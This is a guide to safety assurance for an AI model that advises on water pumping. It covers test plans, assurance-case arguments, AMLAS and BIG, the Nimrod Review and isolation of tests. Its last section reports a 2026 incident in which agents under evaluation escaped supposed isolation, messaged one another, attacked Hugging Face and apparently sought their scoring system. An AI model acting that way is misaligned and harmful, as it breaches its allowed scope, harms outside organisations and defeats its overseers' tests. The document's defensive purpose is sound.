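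Next, the company ranks the components by how soon a wrong output could harm customers and how much each can do without a person's approval. The pump model and the security model rank highest because either could, without approval, leave the pumps off when the reserve is down to two hours. The maintenance agent ranks below them because a bad work order would usually take days to cause harm, and a separate block already stops the agent from taking two pumps out of service at once. The email sorter ranks last, though the company should check how it handles messages about burst mains.

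The ranking may lead the company to reduce a component's authority before testing it. Here, the company limits the pump model to giving advice. The start-stop rule controls the pumps, using its own level gauge, and a recommended setting takes effect only if an operator accepts it. Each accepted setting lasts an hour, after which the rule takes over unless the operator accepts another. An operator therefore makes about 12 decisions in a 12-hour shift instead of 144. The company gives up some of its electricity savings because the model can no longer adjust the pumps every five minutes.

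Which tests to run depends on how each component could fail and what would limit the damage. SERC advises considering resilience from the start of a system's development and evaluating it alongside statistical performance. A company that followed this advice would order the rule's separate gauge when it bought the model, rather than after a failed exercise.

Each test needs one owner with the authority to withdraw the component, and that owner should not be the model's developer. The company also needs a risk owner. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), this person decides whether to accept a remaining risk or spend more on reducing it.

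The company should set pass limits before it sees any results. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) gives good examples for a satellite that detects wildfires. The satellite must place each fire within 200 metres of its true location, prompt an alert within three hours of the fire starting and identify 95% of the active fires it images. False alerts must not exceed the existing service's average of 52 a month. These limits are clear enough to test, although supporting the 95% detection rate with 95% confidence would take 59 fires in a row without a miss.

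The water company's plan might look like this:

| Test | Owner | Evidence needed to pass | Trigger for repeating it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trial of recommendations that don't reach the pumps | Operations engineer | No harmful recommendation from March to September | New model version or input, or a drift alarm |
| Wrong recommendations planted in ordinary shifts | Control-room manager | Operators reject at least 54 of 60 | New screen, new staff, or six months since the last test |
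| Comparison of the level gauge with the flow meters | Instrument engineer | A frozen reading raises an alarm within 15 minutes | New or repaired meter |
| Fallback exercise that starts with an unannounced fault | Continuity manager | Staff restore pumping within two hours | Change to the fallback, or a year since the last exercise |
| Attack on the model and the approval step | Security manager | Testers can't change a setting without approval | New network connection or remote account |
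| Pressure switch test | Safety engineer | The switch stops the pumps at the set pressure | More than one activation in a year |

The company can use its ordinary change process to decide which rows to repeat. For any AI change, Strelczuk would have the company establish what changed, what the change affects, whether the dependency map and recovery plan still hold, and who approves the change. For example, if a new flow meter changed the model's inputs, the company would repeat the gauge comparison and run a new trial, but would not repeat the pressure switch test.

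Incidents should also change the plan. After the frozen sensor, the company would add those five days of readings to its regression suite and a false level reading to its staff drills. It should record errors that are caught before they cause harm, too. If an operator rejects a harmful recommendation during the seven-month trial, it still counts as a failure, and with one failure the trial would have to last about eleven months to support the same limit.

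### Claim, argument, evidence and counter-evidence

An assurance case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptable for a stated use and setting. Engineers call it a safety case when it concerns physical harm. According to Habli and colleagues, the UK nuclear industry first adopted safety cases in 1965 in response to the Windscale fire of 1957, and other British industries followed after accidents of their own.

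An assurance case needs both test results and an explanation of why they support the claim. Feakins and colleagues compare AI with aircraft engines, which are safe because of engineering decisions throughout their development rather than because aircraft don't crash in tests. The assurance case for the pump model therefore has to cover the model's training data and design as well as its trial.

*Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020) divides an assurance case into claims about the system, evidence from observations or experiments, and arguments that connect the two. In one example, the claim is that a test oracle judges answers correctly, and the evidence is that it did so for the previous version of the system. If the requirements have changed since then, that evidence does not support the claim for the new requirements.

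They recommend asking how much more likely the evidence would be if the claim were true than if it were false. One measure of this, from Kemeny and Oppenheim, is:

[P(e | c) − P(e | ¬c)] / [P(e | c) + P(e | ¬c)]

Here, P(e | c) is the probability of seeing the evidence if the claim is true, and P(e | ¬c) is the probability of seeing it if the claim is false. The result is close to 1 for strong evidence, close to 0 for weak evidence and negative for evidence against the claim.

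Suppose the claim is that the pump model makes one harmful recommendation a year, and the alternative is that it makes two. The chance of a clean month is 92% under the claim and 85% under the alternative, so the measure is only 0.04. Three clean years have a 5% chance under the claim and a 0.25% chance under the alternative, so the measure rises to 0.91. A clean penetration test is equally likely under both, so its measure is zero, although it could be good evidence for a claim about intruders. Bloomfield and Rushby usually prefer ratings of low, medium and high to exact numbers.

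An assurance case records counter-evidence as defeaters, which are reasons to doubt the case. An undercutting defeater shows that the evidence does not justify the claim, for example because a trial omitted heatwaves. A rebutting defeater is evidence that the claim is false, such as a harmful recommendation in the trial records. A team that confirms a defeater has to change the system or the argument. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) treats a case as incomplete until the team has dismissed each potential defeater or accepted it as a residual doubt.

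### AMLAS for the model, BIG for the whole system

The University of York's AMLAS is a method for building the part of a safety case about a machine-learning component. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) divides the work into six stages, each of which produces evidence and part of the argument.

| AMLAS stage | Work on the pump model |
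|---|---|
| Scoping | Decide which part of keeping the town supplied depends on the model |
| Safety requirements | Turn that duty into limits that engineers can measure |
| Data management | Show that the records are accurate and include heatwaves |
| Model learning | Record why engineers chose this type of model and how they trained it |
| Verification | Have people outside the development team test it on data its developers did not use |
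| Deployment | Connect it to the real meters, run it beside the existing rule and log its errors |

Safety requirements are often the hardest part, because a model can't learn directly from an instruction such as "keep the town supplied". Hawkins and colleagues turn a car's duty to detect pedestrians into a geometric limit, under which the box the model draws around a person may be at most 10% larger in any dimension than the smallest box that would fit. The water company might require every recommendation to leave at least 1,000 cubic metres in reserve an hour later, even if demand is 20% above the forecast.

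AMLAS allows less evidence for the model if other components or people would catch its errors. It also warns engineers to allow for automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's answer too readily, because an operator who accepts every recommendation adds no protection.

AMLAS takes the requirements for the whole system as given and concentrates on models that learn from labelled examples before they enter service. It therefore suits the pump model, provided the company retrains it offline, but not the maintenance agent. *Safety assurance of Machine Learning for autonomous systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and Picardi, 2025) reports uses in healthcare, cars and aerospace, so a water company might have few examples from its own sector to copy. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) applies AMLAS to an emergency braking system and reports that the process produces 34 pieces of safety evidence, which a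 small utility could struggle to keep up to date.

The more recent BIG (balanced, integrated and grounded) argument covers the whole system. Habli and colleagues combine an ethical argument, an argument about the system in its surroundings, and arguments about each AI model, treating single-purpose models separately from general-purpose ones. The system argument has to cover both normal use and conditions outside those the designers intended. It draws on SACE, an eight-stage York method that sits above AMLAS, according to Lloyd's Register Foundation's *AAIP launch new guidance on the safety of autonomous systems*.

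Cheaper pumping benefits the company and perhaps all its customers, but homes on the highest streets lose pressure first when the reservoir runs low. Pump engineers might not question this distribution of risk, but the ethical argument in BIG requires the company to justify it.

York researchers developed both methods, so the newer one doesn't independently support the older. Habli and colleagues also acknowledge criticism that there is little robust evidence that safety cases are effective as a regulatory approach. The water company has good reason to use the methods to organise its thinking, but following them doesn't prove that the pump model is safe.

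### A short case for a model that only advises

The company's main claim is that the pump model is acceptable as an adviser outside freezing weather, provided an operator approves every setting and each setting expires after an hour. The company defines success as no more than one harmful setting reaching the pumps per year.

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) distinguishes claims that a system is safe only under certain constraints from claims that it is safe because its designers have restricted what it can do. The company makes both kinds of claim. The permitted conditions exclude freezing weather, because the trial ran from March to September. The model also has no account that can send commands to the pump controllers, so it can't act alone even if an operator wants it to.

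| Supporting claim | Main evidence | Result | Remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model makes few harmful recommendations | Statistics | None in 214 days | The people who judged the answers may have missed some |
| Operators reject most harmful recommendations | Statistics | They rejected 54 of 60 planted errors | Real errors may be harder to spot |
| Staff learn quickly of a false level reading | Monitoring | Every frozen reading raised an alarm within 15 minutes | The gauge and flow meters could fail together |
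| The town keeps its water if the model or its data fail | Fallback exercises | The rule took over in all 30 bench tests, and staff started the pumps by hand in 95 minutes | The live exercise took place in mild weather |
| An intruder can't bypass the operator | Security tests | Testers found no way to do so in twelve weeks | Another attacker might succeed |

The clean trial rules out more than about 5.1 harmful recommendations a year, at 95% confidence. The planted errors rule out a miss rate above about 19%. Multiplying these limits gives 0.97 harmful settings a year, just inside the target. Because each limit could be wrong, the company can claim at least 90% confidence that both hold, rather than 95%.

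The multiplication is also valid only if operators miss real errors no more often than planted ones, which the company can't fully test. Bloomfield and Rushby would state such a condition explicitly in the argument. It could easily be false, because a situation that causes the model to make an error may also confuse a person. If operators missed half of the real errors, up to 2.6 harmful settings a year could reach the pumps. The company could reduce this doubt by planting errors that the model made during its development, but some doubt would remain.

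The one-hour limit makes that doubt easier to accept. Suppose the reserve is 2,000 cubic metres at the start of the three-hour morning peak, and an operator accepts a setting that wrongly leaves the pumps off. The town draws 900 cubic metres before the start-stop rule takes over. Over the next two hours, it draws another 1,800 while the pumps supply 1,150, leaving 450. If the operator accepts the same mistake for a second hour, the town runs 150 cubic metres short. The company should therefore require a second person's approval to keep the pumps off for two hours in a row during the peak.

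The company also has to stop retraining the model every month, because the trial results apply only to the version tested. It could retrain once a year and put the new version through the March-to-September trial while the old one continues to advise. The drift checks then matter more, because the model in use may be well over a year old.

### When the model acts alone

If the company removed the approval step and let the model set the pumps every five minutes, every harmful recommendation would reach the pumps. The trial would still rule out only rates above 5.1 harmful recommendations a year. To support the limit of one a year, a single version of the model would have to run for three years without a harmful recommendation. The test with planted errors would no longer support the claim, because nobody would have to approve a setting.

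The calculation for the morning peak fails too. The model can renew its own setting, so a mistake no longer ends after an hour. The alarm for a frozen reading still works, but the company now relies on a person to respond to it.

The staff tested in the fallback exercises were making about 12 pump decisions a shift. After a year of watching the model work alone, they may take longer to understand a fault, much as the airline pilots had more trouble with mental tasks than with handling the controls. The company would have to repeat the exercises with staff who had gone without that practice.

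The change to autonomous control weakens the security evidence more than any other. An intruder who took over the advisory model still had to get a bad setting past an operator, but one who takes over the autonomous model controls the pumps directly. Evidence that nobody could bypass the approval step no longer applies, because that step has gone. New tests would have to show that an intruder who controls the model can't exceed fixed limits or interfere with whatever enforces them.

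An automatic monitor could take the operator's place, and the evidence for it might be stronger. If it switched to the start-stop rule correctly in 30 varied bench tests, the company could rule out a failure rate above about 10%. Combined with the existing trial, that result would support an upper limit of about 0.5 harmful settings a year, if the monitor could detect every kind of harm. But if half of the harmful recommendations damaged pumps by starting them too often, a monitor that checked only the reserve would miss them, and up to 2.6 a year could still get through. To make a good case for letting the model act alone, the company would also need to limit pump starts and test that limit.

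### The Nimrod Review and the search for counter-evidence

A team that sets out to prove a system safe may stop looking for reasons why it isn't. The best-known example is the loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod over Afghanistan in September 2006. Leaking fuel caught fire on a hot pipe, and all 14 people on board died. The aircraft had a recent safety case, but *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (Haddon-Cave, 2017) reports that 40% of the risks the case covered, including the fatal one, remained open or poorly controlled.

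*The Nimrod Review* (2009) is the report of an inquiry, led by the judge Haddon-Cave, into the crash of RAF Nimrod XV230. Its executive summary, reproduced in part in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, blames a widespread assumption that the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. The Ministry of Defence had outsourced the safety case, and no operators at the aircraft's home base helped to write it. *CoDefeater* (2024) uses the crash to illustrate the confirmation bias that can arise when a team tries only to prove its claim.

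Safety cases for AI face the same objection. *Should the AI safety community prioritize safety cases* reports that experts disagree about their value. Building a case forces researchers to state their assumptions, but asking them to argue that a system is safe may encourage them to reason towards the answer they want. The water company would face this pressure if it had already announced the savings from letting the model act alone.

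Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases, which he called "invaluable", but he wanted organisations to write short ones themselves, with a major role for the people who operate and maintain the equipment. He also proposed calling them "Risk Cases" to focus attention on managing risk instead of assuming safety. Feakins and colleagues report that authorities including the Ministry of Defence reviewed and rejected risk cases. According to DE&S, the UK's defence equipment agency, the Review led to the creation of the Military Aviation Authority, which independently regulates and checks defence aviation.

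Independent reviewers reduce the problem only if they examine the system itself. Haddon-Cave found that audits of military safety cases tended to check the process rather than the substance. Bloomfield and Rushby add that outside reviewers are usually involved only occasionally and late, so the team has to look for defeaters throughout its work. At the water company, operators and engineers could write the case, and an outside engineer with no stake in the project could look for flaws in it.

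The company also has to keep a record of the doubts they raise. Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2026), in *Defeater Cards*, reviewed 46 papers and found that current practice was often ad hoc and poorly documented. They propose a card for each defeater that covers what it is, who raised it, when, where it applies, why it matters and how the team will deal with it. One of the water company's cards might read:

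- **What:** operators may miss real errors more often than planted ones
- **Who and when:** an outside engineer, during the first review
- **Where:** settings accepted during the morning peak
- **Why:** up to 2.6 harmful settings a year could reach the pumps
- **How:** use errors from the model's development in the next test, and reopen the card if an operator accepts a harmful setting

The card should stay on file even if the team dismisses the doubt, because a later change could revive it. Gohar and colleagues demonstrated their cards in two case studies but left wider trials and user studies for later, so they have not yet shown that the cards make systems safer. The argument for them is still reasonable, because reviewers need a record of an objection to question it.

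A company can estimate how many doubts, or defeaters, its reviewers have missed. Suppose two reviewers work separately, one finds 12 defeaters, the other finds 10, and 6 appear on both lists. The second reviewer found half of the first one's defeaters. If the second reviewer also found about half of all the defeaters, the total is about 20. Together they found 16, so about four remain. The true number is probably higher, because both reviewers tend to find the obvious ones.

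### Limits on the test itself

A challenge can itself cause harm if the tester or the AI goes beyond the agreed scope. In July 2026, AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, published in August, covers the attack of 11–13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, and OpenAI determined four days later that its agents were probably responsible. METR investigated separately and found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack.

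According to Anadolu Agency, Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had also broken into three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations dating back to April. Anthropic said in an August post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, that it had halted external cyber evaluations. None of these were tests of infrastructure operators' systems, but an operator testing an agent could also wrongly assume that its test network is isolated.

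Isolation therefore needs evidence, like any other claim in the case. Before the water company tests its maintenance agent, an engineer should try to reach a harmless outside machine from the test network and confirm that the attempt fails and raises an alarm. The engineer should repeat the check after any change to the network. If several agents run at once, the company also has to control what they can send to each other.

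The agent should work on a copy of the work-order system with invented crews and no connection to the pumps. It should have no passwords that work on real systems, and its test accounts should expire when the test ends. METR concluded that the agents in the July attack seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the evaluation scored them, so the company should also prevent the agent from accessing its scoring system.

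The company has to decide in advance what will stop a test and who can stop it. That person should have no stake in the test's success, and the stop control has to work even if an agent ignores an instruction. If 1,200 agents each take one action a second, a 15-minute delay allows more than a million further actions, so an attempted connection to an outside system should cut off the test automatically. A person can decide later whether to resume it. After a stop, staff should keep the logs, check that nothing is still running and warn anyone whose systems the agents may have reached.

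Strict isolation makes a test less realistic. An agent that normally looks up spare parts on suppliers' websites would have to use saved copies of those pages, so the test would not show how it handles a new page or an instruction planted in one. When the agent first goes live, the company should let it read real pages but only draft work orders, with a person approving each one before it reaches a crew.
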